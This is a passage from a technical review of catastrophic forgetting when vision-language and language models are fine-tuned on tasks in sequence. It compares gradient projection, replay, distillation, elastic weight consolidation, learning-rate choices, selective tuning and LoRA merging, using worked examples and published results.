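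The distance is also an odd measure of drift, because it compares robot scenes with ordinary visual questions. It stayed between 712 and 758 throughout training, and much of it was probably there from the start because the inputs differ. If so, AEGIS was partly resisting changes that would make the model's representations of robot inputs less similar to those of visual questions, which isn't the same as protecting its answers to those questions.

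### Does projection keep old outputs fixed?

OGD's guarantee assumes that outputs depend almost linearly on the weights. For example, the output f = w₁ + w₂² has gradient (1, 0) when both weights are zero, so OGD allows any step along w₂, but moving w₂ to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network behaves like a linear function of its weights. They also find that departures from this regime matter in practice. OGD can't correct for them by recomputing the stored gradients, since it no longer has the old data.

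GPM works in nonlinear networks. If the first layer's outputs on old inputs stay exactly the same, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on through the network. But when a layer protects only the main directions, its outputs on old inputs shift slightly, and the next layer receives inputs that its stored basis may not cover. These errors can grow with depth.

Adam can also break the guarantee, because it changes the direction of the step. A projected gradient row of (2, −1, −1) is orthogonal to an old input of (1, 1, 1), but Adam's first step turns the row into (1, −1, −1), whose inner product with the old input is −1. AEGIS passes its projected gradients to a version of Adam, so its steps aren't exactly orthogonal to the protected direction. Projecting the optimizer's final step avoids the problem. InfLoRA and KeepLoRA avoid it by freezing A, because if Ax = 0, then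 BAx = 0 however Adam changes B.

Keeping new weights orthogonal to old weights gives a weaker guarantee than keeping them orthogonal to old inputs. Suppose an old LoRA has the row (1, 0) in its A matrix and a new one has (0, 1). The rows are orthogonal, as O-LoRA requires. But the new row maps an old input of (1, 1) to 1, so the new LoRA can still change the output for that input. To protect it, the new row would have to be a multiple of (1, −1).

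O-LoRA's results are correspondingly uneven. In Wang, Li and colleagues' experiments, it barely helped Gemma2-9B but reduced the same MMLU loss from 7.0 to 2.4 points for Llama3-8B. In iGSP, the old and new experts are orthogonal only because they are separate sets of weights, which is true of any two modules. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this orthogonality doesn't extend to the outputs.

### Room for new tasks

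The protected space can only grow. If a layer has 768 inputs, the pretrained weights take up 500 directions, and each task adds 30, then no directions are left after nine tasks. Luo, Zhou and colleagues point out that the layer's width limits the size of KeepLoRA's stored basis. This keeps memory use bounded, but once the basis reaches that limit, the layer has no free directions in which to learn.

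Related tasks share directions, so later tasks may add fewer protected ones. Peng and colleagues' model still learned well over eleven datasets. Raising the share of old input energy treated as free from 10% to 15% improved mean final accuracy only from 87.0% to 87.7%, and 20% gave 87.5%, so a shortage of free directions doesn't seem to have been the main limit. But all eleven tasks were image classification, and a sequence that combined medical scans, charts and robot control might use up the free directions sooner. iGSP avoids a fixed limit by adding experts, which makes the model larger. In CLIP's last layer, seven experts were enough for the eleven tasks.

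When tasks share directions, however, projection may block useful learning. If bird and counting photos produce similar features, most of the counting gradient lies in directions already protected for birds. OGD and GPM remove that part even when it would have lowered the bird loss. GEM and AEGIS remove it only when there is a conflict, so training on a new task can still improve an old one. Projection restricts only how the layers' responses to existing features can change, so the new task can still use those features.

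Zheng and colleagues designed Fwd-Prompt partly to answer this objection by leaving some pretrained directions open to updates. With Fwd-Prompt, InstructBLIP scored 60.5% on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, after training on three other tasks, compared with 59.2% after direct tuning on GQA. But for BLIP-2, most of the benefit from earlier tasks appeared without any projection: direct tuning gave 56.9%, plain sequential tuning 58.2% and Fwd-Prompt 58.8%. Fwd-Prompt evidently didn't block the transfer, but these scores are weak evidence that its projection caused it.

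## Replay, distillation and penalties on weight change

Gradient projection rules out some weight changes altogether. The developer can instead allow any change but add a term to the loss that discourages harmful ones. The ideal loss for the counting stage would be

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + L_old(θ)

where L_old covers birds and everything else the model should keep. This is joint training, and it needs the old data. Replay estimates L_old from a small sample of old examples. Distillation replaces it with a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved, and a weight penalty replaces it with a measure of how far the weights have moved.

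### Replay

In replay, the developer keeps a buffer of old examples and mixes them into later training. Training on these examples supplies an estimate of the missing bird gradient. GEM also stores old examples, but uses their gradients only to restrict the update.

This estimate gets less accurate as the photos are reused. After many passes over the same 500 bird photos, the model fits them closely and their gradients shrink, even if the model is getting worse on photos of other birds.

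*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares training with and without a replay buffer for Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, which add robot control to a pretrained VLM. Both models are trained on simulated tasks in sequence. The table shows how many percentage points a task's success rate fell on average over the later stages, for tasks that involve handling different objects. EWC, explained below, is a penalty on weight change.

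| Training | Pi0 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| New task only | 69.6 | 75.2 |
| New task with EWC | 60.8 | 76.6 |
| New task with replay | −0.7 | 0.4 |

The buffer held 1,000 time steps per task, about 20% of the data. When it held only 100, the two pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points to forgetting, while small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. With 10 steps per task, every model forgot almost everything. Pretrained models therefore need less old data, but they still need some.

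A buffer with a fixed total size reaches this limit as tasks accumulate. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) describes a buffer that holds 20% of the data, split equally among the tasks. After ten tasks, it keeps only 2% of each, the level at which Pi0 and GR00T began to forget. Larger buffers eventually bring smaller gains. In *MSSR* (2026), which trains the text-only Qwen2.5-7B on 11 tasks, the benefit diminished beyond 2,048 examples.

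The share of old data in the training mix matters too. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned text-only models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They drew a fraction p of the examples from the pretraining data, which makes the loss

L_mix = (1 − p) L_new + p L_pretraining

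They recommend p = 1% as a rule of thumb for preventing forgetting. Across 1,500 runs, the rise in pretraining loss closely followed

rise = A D^β / ((1 + Bp) N)^α + E

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the size of the model, and the other constants depend on the kind of text. Mixing in old data thus reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + Bp times larger would. With the published constants, p = 1% divides the first term by about 2 for Wikipedia articles, 4 for scientific papers and 28 for mathematics problems, which are the least like the pretraining data.

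Replaying 1% old data may be too little for a sequence of tasks. In *SuRe* (2025), a language model with a buffer of 300 examples reached a final accuracy of 73.4% when it replayed one random old example for every two new ones, but 66.6% when it replayed one for every sixteen, which is still about 6% of the mix. Bethune and colleagues could draw fresh examples from a large pretraining set, whereas in a task sequence a few hundred stored examples have to represent every earlier task.

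Replay also protects only what the model learned from the repeated data. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested replay of general text during an intermediate training stage of a 1-billion-parameter language model. Replay did little to prevent later fine-tuning from degrading what the model had learned at that stage, while dropout helped considerably.

Developers often can't use replay to preserve pretrained abilities because the pretraining data is closed, as it is for CLIP. A language model can generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model with 2 million parameters learned four simple digit tasks in sequence, and replaying text it had generated without a prompt eliminated the forgetting. But a VLM that outputs only text can't generate the images it would need to replay.

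### Dynamic Gradient Guidance

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with Dynamic Gradient Guidance*, approximate the missing gradient without old examples. If θ_old is the set of weights at the end of the earlier tasks, their estimate of the old gradient at the current weights θ is

ĝ = θ − θ_old

A step against ĝ moves the weights straight back toward their old values. If ĝ is longer than the new task's gradient, the training program shortens it to match. The program then adds ĝ to the gradient from the new task and any replayed examples, but only on a random 5% to 20% of steps, so that the model can still learn.

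The method assumes that the direction back to the old weights resembles the direction in which the old loss falls fastest. In a quadratic bowl, the true gradient is HΔθ, so the two directions always match only if the bowl is equally steep on all sides. In the earlier bowl, ½(10x² + 0.1y²), the true gradient at weights (1, 1) is (10, 0.1), but ĝ is (1, 1). The cosine between them is 0.71, so a small step against ĝ still lowers the old loss. But the step moves x and y back equally, although y hardly affects the old loss.

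The experiments used LLaVA-7B with LoRA on two task sequences. One split the question-answering dataset VQAv2 into ten question types, and the other, UCIT, combined six very different datasets.

| Training | VQAv2, final accuracy | UCIT, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 57.7 (1,000 examples per task) | 57.1 (500 per task) |
| Guidance only | 64.6 | 53.7 |
| Both | 65.2 (500 per task) | 73.8 (2,000 per task) |
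| Joint training | 66.3 | 74.8 |

Guidance alone nearly matched joint training on VQAv2 but did worse than a small replay buffer on UCIT. The run with guidance that reached 73.8 on UCIT also had four times as many stored examples as the replay-only run in the table, so the gain is not all due to guidance.

Li, Gao and colleagues suspect that the estimate breaks down when the data changes a lot between tasks. To test this, they built a sequence from four datasets with similar images, and guidance alone beat replay alone by 4.3 points on average. That average counts every test question equally, so the largest dataset dominates it. If the four datasets are counted equally, the lead is 2.6 points, which still supports their explanation.

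The method is also sensitive to how often it applies the guidance. Applying it at every step cut the UCIT score from 73.8 to 59.0. The main UCIT run used different rates for different tasks, and a developer without old data could not directly tell which rate preserves the old tasks.

### Distillation on the new task's inputs

Distillation lets the weights move as long as the outputs stay the same. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, introduced a version for image classifiers that needs no old images. Before training on a new task, they ran the original network on the new task's images and recorded its probabilities y for the old classes. The training loss then compares these with the current probabilities ŷ:

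L = L_new − λ Σ y'_i log ŷ'_i, with y'_i = y_i^(1/T) / Σ_j y_j^(1/T)

The same formula turns ŷ into ŷ'. The temperature T gives small probabilities more influence. At T = 2, the value they used, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The second term equals the KL divergence between the two softened distributions plus a constant, so it is lowest when the distributions match.

Zhu and colleagues adapted distillation to generative VLMs by computing the KL divergence at up to 1,000 token positions in each answer, with the model from the previous stage as the teacher. This reliably reduced forgetting but sometimes made the model learn the new task less well.

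The weakness is that the inputs come from the new task. Keeping a model's answers to counting questions fixed doesn't necessarily keep its answers about birds fixed. Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee for the divergence on old inputs:

fall in expected score ≤ B √(n × KL / 2)

Here B is the range of possible scores, n is the maximum answer length in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token, measured on the old model's answers to old questions. If answers are scored 0 or 1 and have at most 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.001 limits the fall in score to 32 percentage points. This bound is loose, but divergence measured on new inputs does not limit the fall unless the new data closely resembles the old.

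### The choice of reference data

*Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for CLIP with ZSCL, which distils on 100,000 ImageNet photos and a set of texts that need not describe them. For each photo, the loss compares how the original and current models distribute probability over the texts. A second term compares how they distribute probability over the photos for each text. The teacher is always the original CLIP, because a copy from the previous stage has already drifted.

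They tested several kinds of reference data on MTIL's first task order. The original CLIP's Transfer score, which measures zero-shot ability, was 69.4.

| Images | Texts | Transfer | Mean final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | – | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| Current task | ImageNet class names | 56.7 | 80.2 |
| Flowers | ImageNet class names | 54.7 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 56.8 | 83.0 |
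| ImageNet | Current task's class names | 51.8 | 82.0 |
| ImageNet | Captions from the web | 58.9 | 84.0 |

In Zheng and colleagues' results, the texts mattered more for zero-shot ability than the variety of the images, which they emphasise. Replacing the current task's photos with ImageNet photos hardly improved Transfer, although it raised final accuracy. Replacing the current task's class names with web captions raised Transfer by 7.1 points. This makes sense because distillation over a few class names leaves CLIP's distances between images and other texts free to change.

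Even with the best reference data, Transfer was more than ten points below the original. Adding a plain penalty on weight change raised it from 58.9 to 67.6. The full method, which also averages the weights during training, reached 68.1.

*Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces GIFT, a distillation method that does not need a stored image collection. GIFT uses Stable Diffusion to generate images from the class names in ImageNet and all earlier tasks, then deletes the images after each stage. The teacher is the model from the previous stage. To correct the teacher's mistakes, GIFT also trains the current model to match each generated image to its prompt.

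In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, GIFT scored 69.3 on Transfer and 86.0 on final accuracy, compared with 68.1 and 83.6 for ZSCL. GIFT also changes the losses and the weight penalty, so the gain can't be credited to the generated images alone. The approach depends on the image generator, which can produce a picture of a common bird from its class name but probably not a realistic pathology slide.

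### Elastic weight consolidation

Apart from the limit on its length, Dynamic Gradient Guidance is the gradient of ½‖θ − θ_old‖², a penalty that treats all weights alike. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), penalises changes more heavily in the weights that matter most to the old task. It starts from the quadratic formula for the rise in the old loss after training to a minimum:

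ΔL_old ≈ ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

For 7 billion weights, H would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which reduces the formula to ½ Σ H_ii Δθ_i². It then replaces each H_ii with the corresponding diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix:

F_i = average over old data of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²

This is the average squared effect of a small change in weight i on the log-probability of an answer y. The loss for the new task becomes

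L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

Squared gradients can stand in for curvature because of a property of KL divergence that Luo and colleagues use in their derivation. At the old weights, the KL divergence between the old and current models' outputs on old data is zero, its gradient is also zero, and its Hessian is exactly the Fisher matrix, provided that the answers y come from the old model. EWC is therefore a local approximation to distillation on the old data. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) explains the same penalty as a Gaussian approximation to the posterior over the weights given the old data, with each weight treated as independent.

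Suppose the old task's loss is ½(10x² + 0.1y²), so that F = (10, 0.1), and the new task's loss is ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²]. The table compares EWC at λ = 1 with a penalty of equal strength on both weights, chosen so that both methods give the same loss on the old task.

| Penalty strength on x and y | Final weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 5.05 | 0 |
| 6.8 and 6.8 | (0.13, 0.13) | 0.08 | 0.76 |
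| 10 and 0.1 (EWC) | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.08 | 0.42 |

EWC learns more of the new task for the same amount of forgetting because it lets y move almost freely.

The diagonal approximation fails when the effect of changing one weight depends on the value of another. Suppose the old loss is 5(x − y)² and the weights start at x = y. The diagonal formula predicts that moving each weight by 1 raises the loss by 10, but the actual rise is 0 if they move in the same direction and 20 if they move in opposite directions.

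### What "EWC Done Right" corrects

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify another failure on tasks the model has learned well. In a classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class. Its square is 0.16 when p = 0.6 but only 0.0001 when p = 0.99. EWC therefore assigns almost no importance to the weights of a confident model and barely protects them.

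Part of the problem is that common implementations use the correct label for y. If y came from the model's own outputs, as in the KL derivation, the average square would be p(1 − p), or 0.0099 at p = 0.99. This is about a hundred times larger than with the correct label, but still small.

The remedy, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every class score while computing the importances. With two classes, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.01 and the squared gradient becomes 0.98. The result no longer estimates the curvature of the loss at the old weights, but for confident answers that curvature can understate the effect of a large weight change. If a change reduces the correct class's lead in score by 6, starting from a probability of 0.99, the loss rises by about 1.6, whereas a second-order estimate gives only 0.24. Extra protection for confident answers can therefore make sense when the weights will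 move far.

Liu and Chang trained ViLT, an early vision-language transformer, on four tasks in sequence. With EWC-DR, BWT over the earlier tasks improved from −34.2 to −21.4, and accuracy on newly learned tasks was unchanged. On NLVR2, a true-or-false test about pairs of photos, final accuracy improved from 52.1%, which is close to guessing, to 66.5%. Forgetting was still severe on other tasks, such as VQAv2, where accuracy fell from 67.7% to 33.6%.

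The EWC-DR experiments used the benchmark's published training settings. If those settings included a fixed penalty coefficient λ, EWC-DR's larger importance values also made the whole penalty stronger, and a larger λ might have given ordinary EWC some of the same gain.

Importances computed at the old weights also become outdated as the weights move, so GIFT recomputes them at every step from the gradients of its distillation losses on the generated images. RegLoRA and CPO, a method from Luo and colleagues, protect the weights that changed most during earlier tasks instead of using the Fisher matrix.

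### Memory, compute and privacy

| Method | What the developer keeps | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Examples from every earlier task | Training on the replayed examples |
| Dynamic Gradient Guidance | A copy of the old trainable weights | Very little |
| Distillation | A frozen teacher and any reference inputs | Running the teacher, plus training on any reference inputs |
| EWC | The old weights and one importance per weight | Gradients over the old data after each task |

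Replay can need the least memory of the three methods. If an image takes 200 kilobytes, 2,000 examples take 400 megabytes. For a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per number, the frozen copy used in distillation takes 14 gigabytes, and EWC's old weights and importances take 28. With LoRA, distillation can avoid the second copy when the teacher is the original model, because the developer can recover that model by switching off the adapters.

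Replay is the only one of the four methods that has to keep old examples, so a hospital that must delete its scans can't use it. EWC needs the scans once more after training to compute each weight's importance, and the hospital can then delete them.

When the pretraining data is closed, preserving pretrained abilities is as much of a problem for EWC as for replay. The developer can use a substitute dataset for EWC or distillation, but it will cover only some of those abilities. A broad dataset is easier to assemble for distillation because the examples don't need correct answers.

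## Small learning rates, low-rank updates and selective tuning

Replay, distillation and weight penalties add something to ordinary fine-tuning, but a developer can also change settings that every training run already has, such as the learning rate and which weights to train. If choosing these settings well prevents most forgetting, some of the added methods may only be making up for poor choices.

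### A learning rate ten times smaller

Li and colleagues argue that forgetting in VLMs results mostly from training too aggressively. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B to name objects in ImageNet photos, then also tested it on MMMU and VMCBench, two benchmarks whose questions and images both differ from the training data. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 80.1% of the ImageNet questions correctly and averaged 61.8% on the two benchmarks.

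| Weights trained | Learning rate | ImageNet accuracy | Change on the two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, full | 10⁻⁵ | 91.56% | −33.64 |
| Language model, full | 10⁻⁶ | 91.37% | −1.51 |
| Language model, LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 91.08% | −2.97 |
| Vision encoder, full | 10⁻⁵ | 91.08% | −2.76 |
| Vision encoder, full | 10⁻⁶ | 90.96% | +0.49 |
| Projector, full | 10⁻⁵ | 89.68% | −0.26 |

At the higher learning rate, fully tuning the language model cut the benchmark average to 28.2%, little better than guessing among four options. Dividing the rate by ten removed almost all of that loss and lowered the score on the ImageNet questions by only 0.2 points.

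A lower learning rate helps because it limits how far the weights can move. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. These runs had 80,000 steps, and the rate averaged about half its peak, so a weight could move by roughly 0.4 with a peak rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.04 with a peak of 10⁻⁶. If the weights move a tenth as far in the same direction, the quadratic formula predicts a hundredth of the damage.

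The ImageNet task didn't need large changes to the model, which could already answer four questions in five. Li and colleagues therefore also used the low rate on two subjects the model knew little about. Accuracy at identifying blood cells under a microscope rose from 18.2% to 84.3%, and accuracy at naming surgical instruments rose from 25.6% to 51.3%. The benchmark average fell by less than a point in both cases. They give no results at the higher rate for these subjects, so the low rate may have held back learning, especially on the surgical task.

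The low learning rate didn't work equally well everywhere. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 3.7 points on the two benchmarks, from a starting average of only 41.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B also lost 10 points on new questions about ImageNet objects when trained at this rate.

### Five domains in sequence

Li and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the five domains of MLLM-CL, without replay. In one version, they trained a rank-8 LoRA on each domain and merged it into the model before starting a new one for the next. In another, they fully fine-tuned the model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The table shows final accuracy alongside the results Zhao and colleagues had published for plain LoRA and O-LoRA.

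| Training | Remote sensing | Medicine | Driving | Science | Finance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 28.3 | 15.6 | 35.6 | 62.6 | 34.9 |
| Plain LoRA, as published | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.8 | 18.7 | 70.4 | 28.5 |
| O-LoRA, as published | 62.7 | 35.2 | 16.9 | 34.4 | 92.2 | 48.3 |
| LoRA merged after each task | 77.2 | 59.0 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 90.2 | 65.1 |
| Full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁶ | 79.1 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 91.3 | 66.9 |

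The published LoRA baseline did worse on average than the untrained model. It had learned remote sensing well, reaching 80.7%, but later fell to 26.8%. The merged version reached 77.6% and ended at 77.2%, so the two differed almost entirely in how much they retained.

Merging also reduced accuracy only slightly compared with keeping the tasks separate. When Zhao and colleagues stored a separate rank-8 LoRA for each domain and used a router to choose between them, final accuracy averaged 65.3%, versus 65.1% for a single merged model.

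The baseline probably collapsed partly because its answer habits changed. Zhao and colleagues show examples in which the model trained with plain LoRA, after the finance stage, answers driving questions with letters that match none of the options. That would explain how accuracy on driving fell to 0.8%, far below its level before any training.

The comparison doesn't isolate the setting that made the difference. Li and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores without rerunning those methods. They say they used Zhao and colleagues' training recipe, so the learning rate may not be the cause. The merging could be. The rank could be too, since Zhao and colleagues use rank 128 by default in their own method. Li and colleagues also tested only the five training domains, so their experiment doesn't measure the loss of pretrained abilities.

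### How weak baselines flatter new methods

Papers on forgetting usually include plain sequential LoRA as a baseline, and its score varies widely. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a shared codebase for such comparisons in *PRISM*, partly because earlier work used inconsistent training protocols. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the six UCIT tasks. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives results for the same six tasks.

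| Mean final accuracy on UCIT | *PRISM* | *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 37.9 | 61.2 |
| MoELoRA | 60.8 | 59.0 |
| ModalPrompt | 67.9 | 52.5 |

MoELoRA, which divides the adapter among several experts, beats plain LoRA by 23 points in one paper and loses to it by 2 in the other. ModalPrompt, which trains prompts instead, beats plain LoRA by 30 points in the first paper and loses by 9 in the second. Plain LoRA scored 58.1 and 58.2 on the last task in the two papers, so the two versions learned that task equally well and differed mainly on the earlier ones. The papers may have used different models and settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. Still, reading only one paper or only the other could lead to opposite conclusions about whether the special methods help.

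A bad learning rate can ruin a baseline. In *Merge before Forget* (2025), sequential LoRA on Llama-2-7B-chat, a text-only model, did best at 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻³ its average accuracy was 8.6%, and in one of the three task orders it was zero.

The best learning rate also differs between methods, so comparing them all at the same rate may be unfair. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares variants of LoRA on text-only models. The variant LoRA-GA needed rates more than ten times lower than ordinary LoRA, yet all the variants reached similar scores once each had a suitable rate. The experiments measured learning on a single task rather than forgetting, but they show that a difference in tuning can easily look like a difference between methods. Kurin and Xin found the same problem with methods for combining gradients.

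### Which weights to train

Zhu and colleagues compared the effects of training different parts of the model. For each choice, the table gives the average gain on a task right after training on it and the change in the held-out average after all five tasks. The results for LLaVA-OneVision are averages over three task orders.

| Weights trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
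| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| All MLP matrices | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| MLP gate and up matrices | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |
| Attention projections | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |

In LLaVA-OneVision, training only the gate and up matrices kept nearly all of the learning and avoided over nine tenths of the loss in held-out performance. Training only the attention projections led to less learning but almost no loss in held-out performance. Training both together brought no consistent further benefit.

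Their explanation is based on what each part does. Attention mainly selects and combines information from the image and the question. The gate and up matrices detect features in the result, and the down matrix turns those features into a correction to the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Training the down matrix on counting can therefore make numbers more likely everywhere, which fits the rise in number bias that Zhu and colleagues measured in captions. They predicted from this that freezing the down matrix would reduce forgetting, and then tested the prediction.

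Zhu and colleagues found further evidence of this when they compared each layer's contribution to the token scores before and after training. Most of the change came from the MLPs in the last four or five of the 28 layers. When they froze the last five layers and trained the other 23, the language model learned about as well as with full tuning and avoided most of the drop that followed training on counting.

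The number of trained weights doesn't explain the pattern. The vision encoder has about 0.4 billion weights, half as many as the attention projections have, but training it lowered the held-out average by 10.8 points.

This account of the down matrix is incomplete, however. Attention's output matrix, W_O, also adds corrections to the same vector, yet training it did little harm. Freezing W_O as well cut the learning gain from 24.9 to 14.9 points and improved the held-out change only from −0.6 to +0.2. Freezing the down matrix also doesn't restrict the MLP's output much in principle. In this model, the matrix maps 18,944 features to 3,584 numbers, so new combinations of features could still produce almost any correction. Freezing it seems to make harmful changes less likely, but not impossible.

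The choice of learning rate leaves a bigger gap in the evidence. Zhu and colleagues trained all parts of LLaVA-OneVision's language model at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and everything in Qwen2.5-VL at 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the rate at which Li and colleagues saw a collapse in a smaller model of the same family. Full tuning at a lower rate might have matched selective tuning. To settle this, someone would have to try several rates for each choice of weights to tune and compare forgetting at equal levels of learning.

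The weaker results on LLaVA-NeXT also show that selective tuning doesn't always prevent forgetting. When only the attention projections were trained, the held-out average fell by 7.7 points, but scores fell from 69.2% to 49.4% on ChartQA, which tests chart reading, and from 72.7% to 48.9% on DocVQA, which uses scanned documents. Counting accuracy dropped from 60.5% to 9.9% by the end of the text-reading stage, then returned to 54.7% after training on clocks. Attention-only training evidently didn't prevent this swing, which looks more like a change in how the model answers than a loss of knowledge.

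### Does LoRA learn less and forget less?

In 2024, Dan Biderman and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned with LoRA learn less than fully fine-tuned models but also forget less. This result became a common reason for developers to choose LoRA when they want to preserve a model's other abilities.

The experiments by Li and colleagues support this only when full fine-tuning uses a high learning rate. On the ImageNet task, LoRA lost 3.0 points on unfamiliar questions and images, while full fine-tuning lost 33.6 points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 points at 10⁻⁶. LoRA learned the task almost as well as full fine-tuning did at either rate. In the five-domain sequence, full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁶ finished 1 to 3 points ahead of merged LoRA in every domain.

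Zhu and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full training but did not clearly forget less. They compared LoRA on the MLP layers of LLaVA-OneVision with full training of the same layers, using one task order. The average gain just after each task was 20 points with LoRA and 32 with full training. Much of that gap came from clock reading, where LoRA reached 33.7% and full training 74.0%. LoRA lost slightly less on earlier tasks (an average of 3.9 points, compared with 4.9) but slightly more on the held-out suite (4.2, compared with 3.6).

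Full MLP training lost less held-out performance in that task order than its 15.7-point average over three orders, so LoRA might have compared better in the others. Zhu and colleagues also don't give LoRA's learning rate, and a higher one might have improved its performance on clock reading. Together, the two studies suggest that "learns less and forgets less" is true of low-rank updates only in particular settings.

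### One safe run, then three in a row

A test after a single round of fine-tuning can mislead even when the settings look cautious. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, which produces both text and images. They chose material the model handled badly, because training on material it already handled well would barely change the weights and so could hardly cause forgetting.

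They measured the result mainly by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. One run on Welsh text lowered perplexity on unseen Welsh from 40.7 to 9.6, with a weight change only 1.9% the size of the original weights. Scores on MMLU, POPE and MME, another visual benchmark, changed by no more than the noise, as did the model's image generation. A separate run that taught the original model to draw in an anime style also did not harm its text performance.

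Colasurdo and colleagues then trained the same adapter in three consecutive runs, always with the anime style second. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

| After training on | Welsh | Medical abstracts | General English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Welsh | 9.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| Welsh, anime | 4,634 | 140 | 230 |
| Welsh, anime, medicine | 40.8 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
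| Medicine | 40.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| Medicine, anime | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 |
| Medicine, anime, Welsh | 9.6 | 10.9 | 12.4 |

In the sequence that began with Welsh, the model could write only blank space after the anime stage, although it drew normally in the new style. The medical stage restored its English, but no trace of the Welsh training remained. In the other order, the model kept part of what it had learned about medicine. The team ran each full sequence once, but general English collapsed again when they repeated the anime stage from a different starting point.

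Benchmarks could have missed some of this damage. MMLU, POPE and MME scores hardly changed after the Welsh and anime stages, because these tests compared the probabilities of given answers and did not require the model to write freely. The size of the weight change was no better as a warning, since it was 2.8% when the model could write nothing and 3.3% after the last stage had repaired its English.

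Colasurdo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss function. Janus-Pro predicts text and image tokens with separate output layers on top of a shared language model. The image run changed the shared weights, but its loss depended only on image tokens, so nothing corrected the effect on text. To test this, they repeated the run with a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on general English text close to the original model's. Perplexity on general English then ended at 13.5, and the model learned the style as well as before. Welsh perplexity still rose to 169, because the original model had not learned Welsh and the penalty therefore could not preserve it.

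A lower learning rate helped much less. At one fifth of the rate, the image run still raised Welsh perplexity to 669, and the model had learned nothing by the main measure of style. This suggests that a low rate isn't enough protection, although Colasurdo and colleagues didn't try one as low as the 10⁻⁶ that Li and colleagues used for full fine-tuning.

The two studies used similar learning rates, 10⁻⁴ for Janus-Pro and 8 × 10⁻⁵ for LLaVA, so that doesn't explain why merged LoRA still worked after five domains in the LLaVA study. The kind of output is a more likely reason. All five MLLM-CL domains require text answers, as do the tasks that Zhu and colleagues used, so every stage gave the model some practice in generating text.

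Reusing one adapter may have made things worse. Suppose each LoRA matrix holds a single number. In a new pair with b = 0 and a = 1, only b has a gradient at first, and a step of 0.1 changes the product ba by 0.1. In a trained pair with b = 1 and a = 1, steps of 0.1 in both change the product from 1 to 1.21, about twice as much, and overwrite the numbers that store the previous task's update. Merging instead adds that update to the frozen weights, and the new pair starts with a product of zero. The plain LoRA baseline that forgot so much in MLLM-CL also seems to have started each task from the previous task's adapter.

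Merging alone can't rule out forgetting, because a new adapter can still change the model's outputs on old inputs. Colasurdo and colleagues list merging among the experiments still to be done. Repeating their three runs with a merge after each would show how much of the collapse came from reusing the adapter and how much from training on images alone.

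## Reinforcement learning and drift in the model's outputs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from a dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Several studies have found that models trained this way forget less, even without replay.

### How the two updates differ

Each step of supervised training makes the reference answer more likely, however unlikely the model found it before.

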